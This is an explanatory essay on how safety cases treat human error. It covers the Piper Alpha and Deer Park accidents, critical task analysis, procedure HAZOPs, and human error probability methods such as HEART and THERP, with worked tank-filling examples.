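# Human error and operator factors in safety cases, from process plants to AI

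## What a safety case is and where people appear in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for oil platforms, nuclear stations, railways and military equipment, and AI developers have lately borrowed the form. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and limits it to a given application in a given environment. If the use changes, someone has to make the argument again. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the case, which contains all of a project's safety information and the arguments built on it, from the report, which summarizes those arguments and is the document outsiders usually see.

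Other laws require hazard reports that serve much the same purpose under other names. European and British rules for high-risk chemical sites require a safety report. US rules require a process hazard analysis, in which a team studies what can go wrong in a chemical process.

The company legally responsible for the hazard, known as the duty-holder, writes the safety case. Some laws call this company "the operator", but that word is better kept for the person doing the task. The regulator reads the case and, under stricter regimes, decides whether the installation may run. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, argued that the great deal of time managers spend writing the case is justified because they come to understand the risks of their own installation. He did not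 consider helping the regulator the main purpose. He also expected managers to consult the workforce on the key elements of the case.

### From Flixborough to Piper Alpha

Two accidents in the 1970s did most to bring about the European rules. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 workers, and in 1976 a release of dioxin contaminated Seveso in Italy. The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982, and Britain put it into law in 1984 through regulations that applied only onshore.

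On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary presented Cullen's report to Parliament in November 1990. According to Hansard (1990), Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each company should assess its own installation and present the result as a safety case, covering its safety management, its control of major hazards, and refuge and escape for the people on board. No new installation was to start up until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them.

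The main new feature of the offshore regime was that the regulator had to accept the safety case. Barrell explained that an onshore company only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore company had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent for a regulator to demand a demonstration and then decline to judge it.

Much of the accident depended on what people knew. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) retells the sequence the inquiry thought most likely, since most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived. Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate (mainly liquid propane) into the export oil line. Pump A was out of service for work on its motor coupling. Under a separate permit, maintenance workers had also removed its pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a blind flange, a blank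 metal plate. Nobody leak-tested the plate. At about 21:45 pump B tripped and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the separators and would eventually have shut down the whole platform, according to a summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The night shift knew that pump A was down for maintenance but believed the work had not begun, so they started the pump. As little as 30 kg of condensate escaped past the loose plate in thirty seconds and ignited.

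The incoming shift did not know about the valve because the outgoing shift had mentioned the pump work at handover but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded it, according to *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from CCPS, an American process safety body. The valve was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. Its suspended permit was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade and not by location, so even an operator who checked the pump's papers could have missed it. The isolation valves had no locks to stop operators from repressurising the pump.

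### Three places for a person in an accident

People can start an accident sequence. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) is the general guide from HSE, the regulator, to human factors, which are the features of the job, the person and the organisation that affect how well people perform. It describes a road tanker driver who was filling his tanker with flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He closed the valves, answered the phone, came back and drove off with the hose still attached. The fixed pipework broke and about a tonne of liquid escaped.

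People also have to respond to upsets that begin elsewhere. In an example from the same guide, an operator expected filling a tank to take about half an hour, but someone had since fitted a wider inlet pipe. When the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed.

Then there is the fault that someone leaves behind during maintenance or testing, which does no harm until the day the equipment has to work. Piper Alpha's blind flange was one. The platform's fire pumps were another. Staff switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, for fear that the intakes would suck a diver in, and since diving was routine the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night, smoke and flame kept everyone from reaching them. (Whether automatic pumps would have saved the platform is less certain. Macleod and Richardson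 point out that the water nozzles often clogged with scale and that the first explosion may have broken the fire main.)

Each of these places calls for different evidence. For an error that starts a sequence, the analyst needs to know how often people do the task and how often they get it wrong. For a response, the analyst needs to know whether someone will notice the problem, understand it and act in time, and for a hidden fault, how long it can remain before a test finds it. The places can also overlap. The night shift on Piper Alpha was responding to one upset when it caused a far worse one. HSE's guide also gives weight to operators who catch an incident early, and a good safety case will often depend on them.

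### Kinds of error

Human error, in the broad sense, is an action or omission that departs from what the task needed, whatever its cause. The term implies no blame. HSE calls this whole class "human failure", reserves "error" for unintended departures, and calls a deliberate departure from a rule a "violation".

A slip is an action that comes out differently from the plan. A chemist working out how much base to add to two similar reactions transposed the figures. One batch ran with 70% of the base it needed, and the runaway reaction destroyed the plant. A lapse is a failure of memory, like the tanker driver's. Slips and lapses happen in familiar work that needs little conscious attention, so skilled people are as prone to them as novices. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. The man filling the tank made a mistake when he applied a rule that had always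 worked. In unfamiliar situations where no rule fits, people have to reason from first principles and can misdiagnose the problem.

Violations are seldom malicious. They typically happen when people want to get the job done and a rule does not fit the working day. On Piper Alpha, the written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work site and sign off each permit together. Both groups were busy at the change of shift, so maintenance workers began signing the permit alone and leaving it in the control room or the safety office.

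The types matter mainly because the remedies differ. HSE warns companies against relying on training to deal with slips and lapses, since the person already knew what to do; better design helps more. Training does help with mistakes, and NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore regulator, says in *Human factors* that discipline is an inappropriate response to them. A single event can involve more than one type. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres, but the flow stops at 3,400. He suspects a faulty overfill probe and may override the protection. If he does, he has broken a rule because he misread the situation, and a company that treats the event only as a violation will overlook the mistake that led to it.

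HSE also distinguishes between active and latent failures. Active failures have an immediate effect and are usually made by front-line people, such as drivers and control room staff. Latent failures, such as poor layout, too little supervision or ineffective training, are made by people removed in time and space, such as designers and managers. They stay hidden until an event triggers them, and HSE considers them at least as dangerous as active failures. A loosely fitted flange doesn't belong clearly to either category, because it results from front-line work but has a delayed effect. This is one reason to treat maintenance faults separately.

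### Why "operator error" is where the analysis starts

On 10 October 2024, two contract workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened the wrong flange. The correct one was about five feet away, on piping that refinery staff had already emptied and isolated. The pipe they opened contained pressurised hydrogen sulphide. More than 27,000 pounds of the gas escaped, killing one of the two workers and an employee of another contractor who was working downwind. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in February 2026.

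Workers at a refinery opened the wrong flange, but that error alone explains little about the fatal hydrogen sulfide release. The refinery had two neighbouring units, which the CSB described in an earlier update as identical in function and capacity. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026) reports that the drawings and flange lists did not distinguish the nearly identical pipe segments, and that the tag on the correct flange hung out of view. So the workers looked for the kind of unlocked flange they had seen elsewhere in the refinery. Supervisors had moved them that day from a unit that was shut down to one that was partly running, and nobody had specifically told them of its dangers. The workers did overlook a written instruction to stop and fetch an operator before opening the pipe, but it was part of a broad permit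 that covered several jobs and had no clear hold points.

If the refinery had only dismissed the two workers, the next crew would have faced the same twin pipes with the same hidden tag. The second death also depended on a decision to let other people work downwind of a pipe-opening job in a live unit. The CSB adds that opening the wrong equipment is a common accident in the industry and that no industry-wide standard addresses it, which suggests that the problem went beyond two careless individuals.

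HSE's 1999 guide gives an estimate that up to 80% of accidents may be attributable, at least in part, to what people did or failed to do. By the same reasoning, this well-known figure is less significant than it looks. People design, build, run and maintain everything on a plant, so it is surprising that the figure is not higher. Lord Cullen came to a similar view of Piper Alpha. He told a conference in 2013 that he had expected an inquiry about hardware, and Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes him as saying that technical and human failures are often "indicators of underlying weaknesses".

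Performance influencing factors are the conditions that make error more or less likely. HSE lists, among others, the design of displays and controls, distraction, time pressure, workload, competence, morale, noise and communication. The hidden tag and the sudden change of unit at Deer Park were such factors. The idea is important in this field because a company can inspect these conditions in advance, predict where errors are likely and change the conditions, rather than only count errors afterwards. A regulator can reasonably ask whether it has done so.

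### How far the risk must come down, and by what means

British law sets the standard by a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty-holder weighs a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and may leave a precaution out only if these are grossly out of proportion to the gain. If a device that stops a tanker from leaving with its hose attached cost slightly more than the spills it prevented, the company would still have to fit it. Barrell stressed that the burden of proof lies with the duty-holder.

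Safety measures are chosen according to the hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard or engineering it out before procedures and training. For the tanker, a device that prevents the drive-away ranks above a checklist, which ranks above a talk about taking care. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, places "administrative" measures low on the hierarchy and notes that they do not deal effectively with every type of error.

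Together, the two rules mean that a company can write "the operator will close the valve" only after showing why no reasonably practicable device could close it instead. Anderson (2003), an HSE human factors inspector writing about the British chemical-site regulations in *Human Factors and COMAH*, thought that physical measures could replace manual intervention in many cases, but he did not think engineering could remove people altogether. Automation needs more maintenance, which is a common source of major accidents, and an operator who only watches a process is less ready to take over when something goes wrong.

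Every safety case still relies on people to some extent, and companies have often defended that reliance badly. Many of the safety reports that reached Anderson's team read as if nobody worked at the site. A company would describe an alarm as critical to safety and document the reliability of its electronics, but not address whether the person in the control room would respond. Others relied on heroic action in an emergency, which Anderson, borrowing from a colleague, called the "superman approach". Some offered a "magic number", such as a probability of 0.0001 that the operator would miss the alarm, and gave no source for it. Anderson was reporting an inspector's experience and gave no count of how many reports had these faults, but HSE still warns against them. It tells companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, will detect the problem and will act at once, or that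 people will always follow procedures.

Companies usually answer that their operators are well trained and experienced, which may well be true. But such people still make slips, and the answer does not show a regulator whether this person, at this panel, with this many alarms sounding, has time to do the right thing. Anyone who writes or reads a safety case therefore has to ask what evidence justifies the company's assumption that people will act as the case requires.

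## How critical tasks and possible errors are found

Before a company can defend its reliance on people, it has to know which of their tasks matter and how each could go wrong. Companies usually find this out through critical task analysis. A critical task is one in which human error could start a major accident, worsen it or keep it from being stopped. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), from a British professional body for the energy industry, divides the work into eight stages. The company lists its major accident scenarios, finds and ranks the tasks that affect them, watches how people do the most important ones, breaks those tasks into steps, looks for possible errors and chooses remedies. It then puts the remedies in place and reviews whether the exercise was worth the effort. The analysis is mostly qualitative, because estimating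 the probability of human error takes a lot of work and the results are often very uncertain.

In an invented example, a company fills a storage tank with flammable liquid 100 times a year. The operator lines up the valves, watches the level and stops the transfer when the tank is full enough. If the level goes too high, an alarm sounds in the control room 15 minutes before the tank would overflow. If the level keeps rising, a separate automatic trip closes the inlet.

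### From accident scenarios to a ranked list of tasks

An existing site can usually take its scenarios from its safety report. For the tank, the main scenario is an overflow that ignites. The Energy Institute limits the analysis to catastrophes of this kind. Companies should separately handle risks such as trapping a finger while tightening a bolt, even when they arise during a critical task.

The analyst then looks for every task that touches the scenario. These include filling the tank, responding to the alarm and testing the trip, since a technician who leaves the trip disabled removes the last safeguard. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, suggest finding such tasks with a bow tie, a diagram that puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. (The Energy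 Institute refers readers to a white paper by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors for the rules of drawing one.) The analyst asks who operates, tests and repairs each safeguard. No single source gives a complete list of tasks. Maintenance tasks are easy to miss because many have no written procedure and contractors do some of them.

How widely the analyst defines a task also matters. "Open valve" is too narrow because it leaves out going to the right tank, checking its level and picking out the right valve. "Draining" is too wide, since draining one vessel may have little in common with draining another. Henderson and Hunter, consultants with over ten years of experience in this work, give the example of removing a pig, a device that travels through a pipeline, from the chamber where it arrives. Opening the chamber door is the dangerous step, and its safety depends on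 whether someone has already isolated and depressurised the chamber.

Large sites then have to rank their tasks. The simplest scheme is a grid that combines how bad a failure would be with how much the task depends on people. HSE published a more detailed one in 1999, with five questions: how hazardous the system is, whether the task introduces ignition sources, how far it changes the plant's configuration, how much damage an error could do, and whether it involves defeating protective devices. *Safety Critical Tasks and Management of Human Error* (Miguez, Roels and Cameron, 2019) describes a version for the oil company CNOOC's offshore installations, in which each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more ranks as high, 8 or 9 as medium, and 7 or less as low. Only medium and high tasks go on to error analysis.

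Filling the hypothetical tank might score 3 for the hazard, 3 for the possible release, 1 for some simple valve changes, and 0 for both ignition sources and defeated protection. The total of 7 would rank the task as low and exclude it from further study, even though it could cause a major fire. One more point, say for static electricity, would make it medium. Henderson and Hunter have seen the opposite problem, where tasks with no link to a major accident score highly because they are complicated. They prefer to select tasks by hazard first and use scores only to set the order of study.

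The Energy Institute tells analysts to overrule a task's score when they have good reason, and to record the reason, but not to adjust the score until they get the answer they want. At one North Sea company, starting a compressor scored highly, but experienced staff considered it well understood and largely automated, so the company overruled the scores and also analysed some rarer tasks that scored lower. It selected about ten tasks per platform from a list of around 80 procedures.

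### Watching the task and breaking it down

The analyst learns from documents how people should do a task, and from interviews how they say they do it. To see how they really do it, the analyst walks through the task on the plant with someone who does it regularly and explains each action. The Energy Institute reports that some practitioners prefer this to watching a live job, because they can ask questions without interrupting at a critical moment. A walk-through also reveals conditions that a desk study would probably miss, such as poor lighting or equipment that is hard to open. People will only admit to shortcuts if they trust the analyst, so the company has to promise that nobody will suffer for what they say.

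The analyst then writes the task down as a hierarchy, with the goal, such as "fill the tank", at the top and the main steps below it. The analyst breaks these steps into smaller actions only where an error could matter. Some steps are mental, such as deciding whether an alarm is genuine. Henderson and Hunter disagree with the claim, which they often hear, that every step is important. When a ship unloads, an operator who leaves a drain valve open may cause a spill, but one who forgets to remove the locking pin from the loading arm only causes a delay, because the arm won't move.

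They also argue that existing safeguards should affect how critical a step is. If the tank had no trip, an operator who missed the alarm would probably cause an overflow. With a trip, the response to the alarm is less critical, but testing the trip then needs its own analysis.

### Guidewords, recovery and remedies

To find possible errors, a team takes each important step and applies guidewords, which are short prompts such as "omitted", "too late", "wrong order" and "right action on the wrong object". Other prompts cover checks, communication and deliberate departures from the procedure. Going through the whole list at every step would take too long, so the leader usually picks the most useful prompts. Miguez and colleagues found a long list difficult to apply and replaced it with plain questions, such as how someone might do only part of a step or do it at the wrong time. Henderson and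 Hunter first ask the team for the worst thing that could go wrong, then use the guidewords to find what the team has missed.

For each error, the team records what would follow, which controls already exist and whether someone could recover. Recovery means noticing the error, working out what went wrong and correcting it in time. Analysts who ignore it will overstate the human contribution to risk, as the Energy Institute points out. They can just as easily be too generous. One of the institute's own sample tables counts it as recovery that a supervisor "may detect" an incomplete shutdown, which is worth little unless the supervisor actually checks. (The same table does go on to recommend making sure of that.)

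For the invented tank, part of the result might look like this.

| Step | Possible error | Consequence if nobody recovers | Existing control or chance of recovery | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the free space in the tank | Operator omits the check | The delivery is larger than the tank can hold | Operator sees the level rising; alarm; trip | Control system blocks a transfer larger than the free space |
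| Line up the valves | Operator opens the inlet to the wrong tank | Liquid enters a tank that nobody is watching | Operator notices that the level in the intended tank is not rising | Interlock stops the pump from starting until the right valves are open |
| Watch the level and stop the transfer | Operator stops it too late because of another job | Level passes the normal limit | Alarm, 15 minutes before overflow; trip | Meter stops the transfer at a preset quantity |
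| Respond to the alarm | Operator assumes that it is false | Only the trip can prevent an overflow | Trip | Repair the causes of false alarms; put a stop button beside the alarm display |
| Test the trip | Technician leaves the bypass on afterwards | Trip will not work when the tank needs it | Next test; review of bypasses at shift handover | Bypass switches itself off after a set time |

The team follows the hierarchy of controls when choosing improvements. It looks for ways to remove the hazard, automate the person's part, block the consequences or force the right action with an interlock before it considers lighting, procedures, supervision or training. New equipment creates new opportunities for error, so the team has to analyse those too. For example, the trip protects the tank from an inattentive operator, but a technician could leave it on bypass.

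Henderson and Hunter separate what went wrong, which they call the failure mode, from why it went wrong. An operator may leave a valve closed through a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation, and the cause matters if the remedy is training or a better label. The cause matters much less if an interlock makes the error impossible, but the team should then ask whether operators would have a reason to bypass the interlock.

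Some performance influencing factors, such as labelling, fit neatly into an analysis of one task, but Henderson and Hunter find that fatigue usually doesn't. People asked about it reply that they are tired but that their tiredness has nothing to do with the task. Henderson and Hunter suggest that companies assess fatigue, staffing and workload separately, across the whole site.

### What an ordinary HAZOP misses

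Many sites already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team divides the plant into sections and uses prompts such as "more flow", "no flow" or "high level" to ask what would happen if conditions in each section departed from the design. People appear mainly as causes and safeguards. For the tank, the entry under "high level" might list "operator fails to stop transfer" as a cause and "operator responds to alarm" as a safeguard. Both may be correct, but the entry does not show which step went wrong or why, or whether a distraction that caused the error could also keep the operator from responding to the alarm.

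A HAZOP also tends to assume that the plant is running normally. During start-up, shutdown and maintenance, people do more by hand and in a set order, with less practice, and some of the usual safeguards may be off or unable to work. Bridges and Al-Zahrani (2019), in *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs*, illustrate this with the BP refinery at Texas City, where a major accident occurred in 2005. The site's HAZOP team had decided that a high-level switch on a distillation column was not critical, because instruments in neighbouring units would show a problem and an operator would see the level on rounds twice a shift. During start-up, however, operators routinely filled the column above the switch, and readings in the neighbouring units fluctuated anyway. Bridges and Al-Zahrani think a study of the start-up steps would probably have identified the switch as critical,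 which is plausible, though they were writing with knowledge of the accident.

They also claim that the usual studies of continuous running find only 5–10% of the accident scenarios that can occur in start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and that about 70% of major accidents happen during these non-routine operations. Bridges works for a consultancy that leads hazard studies and trains others to lead them, so the company has an interest in the answer. The 70% has some support from a list that Bridges and others compiled of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010, 69% of which happened during non-routine operations. If a plant spends 5% of its time in those operations and has 70% of its major accidents then, an hour of non-routine work is about 44 times as likely to produce a major accident as an hour of normal running, which falls within their own range of 30 to 50. But these figures don't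 show how many of the accidents an ordinary HAZOP had missed, so the 5–10% remains a consultant's estimate.

Bridges and Al-Zahrani say that adding "start-up" as another prompt in an ordinary HAZOP is not enough, because the team is still thinking about equipment in normal operation.

### Studying the procedure step by step

The remedy Bridges and Al-Zahrani propose is to apply the HAZOP method to the written procedure. The team treats each action as it would a section of plant, and asks what would happen if someone skipped it, did only part of it, did too much or too little, did it out of sequence, did something else as well, or acted on the wrong thing. The team may also ask whether the procedure itself lacks a step. In a shorter version, the team asks only what happens if someone skips the step or does it wrong. Bridges and Al-Zahrani consider this version the best choice for most procedures.

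Suppose the procedure for returning the invented tank to service after technicians have worked on it ends with "remove the trip bypass" and "start the transfer". When the team applies "out of sequence" to these steps, it considers what happens if the operator starts filling while the trip is still bypassed. An ordinary HAZOP of the tank would probably have listed the trip as a safeguard without examining it further.

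The team assumes that someone will eventually depart from the procedure and asks whether enough safeguards remain when that happens, rather than checking whether the procedure is correct. A conventional job safety review covers burns, falls and similar injuries, so it can miss errors that make the process itself dangerous. Bridges and Al-Zahrani describe an operator who opens a steam valve before a feed valve. Opening the valve may not injure the operator, but it could overheat the reactor and start a runaway reaction.

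They trace this kind of study to the chemical company ICI in the 1960s and call it the oldest form of HAZOP, whereas the Energy Institute dates "human HAZOP" from the 1980s. It now overlaps heavily with critical task analysis, and a team can use it for the error-finding step. The main difference is that it starts from a written procedure, so if operators work differently, the team will look for errors in steps that nobody takes. Some tasks have no procedure. Henderson and Hunter often find this with control room responses, which sites may describe only in training material or alarm manuals. Bridges and Al-Zahrani want at least one senior and one junior operator in the room, which helps, but the team still needs to compare the procedure with how operators do the job.

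### What companies found, and where analyses go wrong

The Energy Institute describes a study by Ellis and Holt at a chemical site where operators pumped organic peroxide out of 200-litre drums. The vapour in a drum could explode, so the operator first connected a hose and flushed the drum with nitrogen. Interlocks prevented pumping until the nitrogen had flowed for long enough, but they could not detect whether the hose was connected to the right drum, or to any drum. When the team watched the job, it saw that the different fittings on plastic and metal drums distracted operators from the critical steps. The team concluded that no device could reliably detect a missing hose. It recommended keeping the adaptors for the fittings within reach, and the operator's signature on a checklist remained the control. Buying the peroxide in only one kind of drum would rank higher in the hierarchy of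 controls because it would remove the need for adaptors.

At Hickson & Welch, a speciality chemicals company, the analysis followed a runaway reaction and a formal notice from HSE. Marsden, Bendig, Berman and colleagues (2003), in *Human Factors and COMAH – The Challenge of Existing Plant*, report that the step-by-step instructions for a batch contained more errors than anyone had expected, and that experienced staff had been working around them. In some abnormal situations operators were the only defence if an interlock failed, and the team suspected that relying on interlocks every day made operators less aware of this. The same item of equipment could be critical for one product and unimportant for the next, and maintenance workers could not tell which by looking at it. The company had not previously planned to consider human factors in its HAZOPs.

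Miguez and colleagues assessed over 400 tasks for CNOOC. They judged the method simple and generally effective at showing where human error mattered most, although tasks usually scored zero on the question about ignition sources, so it did little to distinguish them.

These accounts are good evidence that the method finds faults that companies did not know about or had come to tolerate. They are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because the people who did the work wrote them and none compares accident rates before and after the work. The Energy Institute mentions reported improvements in safety but gives no figures.

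Companies can easily end up with too many tasks to analyse. One company with 60 process units began with a list of 14,000 and cut it to 1,400, whereas a site that stored and distributed liquefied gas needed only 12. A complicated task can take several days to analyse and a simple one half a day, so a company that labels every procedure critical will either never finish or rush its analysis of the important ones. Analysts can also go into too much detail on a single task. Hickson & Welch's analysts kept getting drawn into questions of product quality, which slowed them down and added to an already long list of recommendations.

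Another mistake is to do the analysis at a desk. Henderson and Hunter report that sites commonly review a procedure by having someone read it alone in a quiet moment, make one or two small changes and decide that it is close enough. They have often found fundamental problems in tasks that had recently passed such a review. When they asked a group why it did each part of a task, the group sometimes redesigned the task, and a few times stopped doing the task because it added little or created new risks.

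The Energy Institute treats it as a sign of poor work if a team keeps proposing better training without asking whether the company could remove the hazard. Teams can fall back on more checking in much the same way. Many of the recommendations at Hickson & Welch strengthened existing checks, and Marsden and colleagues defend this, arguing that changes to an existing plant would often have been impractical or too expensive. That may be right, but a company that relies on more checking still has to show that the checker would catch the error.

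Even a careful team can only analyse the errors it thinks of. Henderson and Hunter acknowledge this and note that HAZOP has the same weakness. They suggest that companies might also monitor conditions such as staffing and workload daily, and postpone a planned task when several of them are bad at once.

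## How error probabilities are estimated and how far they can be trusted

A company that relies on someone to answer an alarm or check a colleague's work may want to estimate the chance that the person fails. Pumps, valves and trips already have failure rates, and a numerical risk assessment can include people in the same way only if they have a comparable figure. That figure is the human error probability, which is the expected number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If operators are expected to mishandle 3 of every 1,000 alarms, their error probability is 0.003.

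Errors in the tasks that matter are usually too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting them. The high-level alarm on the invented tank might sound once a year. If operators failed to deal with it one time in fifty, the company could expect to wait about fifty years for the first failure. Analysts therefore borrow figures from similar tasks elsewhere and adjust them for local conditions. This is the numerical side of human reliability analysis, and most of its methods come from nuclear power. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a survey for HSE, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 possible tools and considered 17 of them potentially useful for major hazards.

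### HEART: a base rate and a set of multipliers

Jerry Williams, a British human factors specialist, proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. It is quick to apply and works in any industry. The analyst first matches the task to one of nine generic types, each with a base probability of error, and then goes through 38 "error-producing conditions", which are performance influencing factors that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier for the probability of error, which is about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for shortage of time, and 1.2 for ill health.

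Conditions are rarely as bad as they could be, so the analyst also judges what share of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

error probability = base × [(E₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

E is a condition's maximum effect, and p is the assessed share of that effect. The bracket ranges from 1 when p is 0, where the condition changes nothing, to E when p is 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst caps any higher result at 1.

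The closest generic type for the response to the tank's alarm is probably returning a system to its original state, or moving it to a new one, by following a procedure with some checking. Its base probability is 0.003. The operator has 15 minutes, which is enough but not generous if other alarms are sounding, so the analyst might set the share for time shortage at 0.2. Time shortage has a maximum effect of 11, so the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. If the operator is also fairly new, inexperience has a maximum effect of 3, and a share of 0.5 gives (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated error probability is then 0.003 × 3 × 2 = 0.018, or about one failure in 55 alarms.

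The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. The error probability for the same alarm response is 0.003 if both shares are set to 0 and 0.099 if both are set to 1. The choice of task type matters even more. An analyst who thinks the operator has to work out what is happening might choose "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill", which has a base probability of 0.16. The same two conditions would then raise the probability to 0.96, and the analyst would have to assume in the safety case that the operator nearly always fails.

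HEART also multiplies the effects of the conditions as if the conditions were independent. In the tank example they may not be, since a new operator works more slowly and so has less time to spare. Multiplying by 3 and again by 2 could count part of the same problem twice.

### Where the multipliers come from

Critics long complained that Williams had never fully released the data behind his multipliers. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers against the literature. From about 25,000 papers and other sources, they kept 180 papers whose studies had at least ten people in each condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors.

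Bell and Williams judged 32 of the 38 conditions and multipliers fit for purpose. A multiplier passed if new evidence agreed with it or if nobody had published anything to challenge it, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The multiplier for conflict between short-term and long-term objectives kept its original value, although they acknowledge that nobody had studied this condition systematically. They raised the other six multipliers, for example from 1.3 to 2 for high emotional stress and from 1.2 to 3 for inconsistent displays and procedures. The new value of 1.2 for having more people present than the task needs rests on two old studies and a newer one, which found that people were more likely to fail a driving test with another candidate in the car.

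The two added conditions are distraction, which can multiply the probability of error by up to 4, and time of day, which can multiply it by up to 2.4. People are most reliable at around four in the afternoon and least reliable at around three in the morning. If the tank's alarm sounded at 3 a.m., the estimate would rise from 0.018 to about 0.043.

Williams was checking his own method, and his company paid for part of the work. Still, the review probably makes the direction of each effect and the rough ranking of the effects by size more credible. Bell and Williams acknowledge that the open question is how big the effects are. A companion review of the generic task types searched some 35,000 papers, found 175 usable sources and left most of the base values unchanged.

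### THERP: building the probability from steps

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is older and more laborious than HEART. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 1983 he and Henry Guttmann set it out in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). HEART gives one probability to a whole task, whereas THERP divides the task into small steps. The analyst looks up a probability of error for each step in the handbook's tables, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and then puts the steps into an event tree, a diagram with a success branch and a failure branch at each step.

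Suppose, using made-up values, that the operator has a 0.01 chance of not recognising the tank's alarm and, after recognising it, a 0.003 chance of pressing the wrong button. The probability of missing the alarm is 0.01, and the probability of recognising it but pressing the wrong button is 0.99 × 0.003 = 0.00297, so the response fails with a total probability of 0.01297. When every failure probability in the tree is 0.01 or smaller, the handbook allows the analyst to ignore the success branches and add the failure probabilities, which here gives 0.013.

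The analyst adds recovery as another branch. If a colleague would catch nine out of ten failures in time, the total drops to about 0.0013. Bell and Holroyd note that THERP gives more weight to recovery than most methods. It also needs far more labour, and its users may need one or two weeks of training. Swain later wrote a shortened version, ASEP, because a full analysis took a team of specialists a long time.

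### What a second checker is worth

That calculation is weak where it assumes a colleague will catch nine failures out of ten. People who work together share assumptions, training and distractions, and a checker who trusts the person being checked may barely look. THERP accounts for this through dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely.

Suppose a technician who tests the tank's trip leaves the bypass on once in 100 tests. A supervisor checks afterwards and, if working completely independently, would also miss the bypass once in 100 checks. THERP has five levels of dependence, and multiplying the two probabilities, which leaves the trip on bypass once in 10,000 tests, is correct only at the lowest level, zero dependence. In the table, k is the checker's basic error probability, here 0.01.

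| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both fail | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 7 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 (no benefit) |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a) × k. Here a is the share of cases in which the checker repeats the first person's error, and k is the checker's usual failure rate, which applies in the remaining cases. The value of a is 0% at zero dependence, 5% at low, about 14% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete dependence.

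With low dependence, the supervisor is therefore about six times as likely to miss the bypass as simple multiplication would give. Under the formula, making the supervisor ten times as accurate, by cutting k from 0.01 to 0.001, would only reduce the chance of missing the bypass from 0.06 to 0.051. The company would gain much more by reducing the dependence, for example by having the supervisor read the state of the bypass from the control system instead of asking the technician.

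Analysts choose the level of dependence by asking whether the two tasks are related and whether they are close together in place and time. They are strongly tempted to choose zero dependence, which lets them multiply the two probabilities. Multiplying two ordinary probabilities of 0.01 gives 0.0001, the figure that Anderson, the HSE inspector, complained of seeing in safety reports without a source. Some nuclear analysts set a minimum probability for any combination of human errors, partly because anyone can otherwise make the answer as small as they like by splitting a task into enough supposedly independent steps.

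Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that nobody documented a basis for the 5%, 14% and 50% levels. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park tried to measure a instead. They checked records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor to see how often students who failed one action also failed a later one. In their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%, always above THERP's moderate level. The evidence is thin, because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 students, only one or two of whom failed both actions. Yang and Park also had to assume a value for k. They took 0.001 from another method because they expected the students' own error rates to include some dependence already. That looks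 far too low for these students, who failed one of the actions in a third of the trials. With a k of one third for that action, one of the estimates drops from 53% to about 30%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding more data.

### SPAR-H, Petro-HRA and IDHEAS

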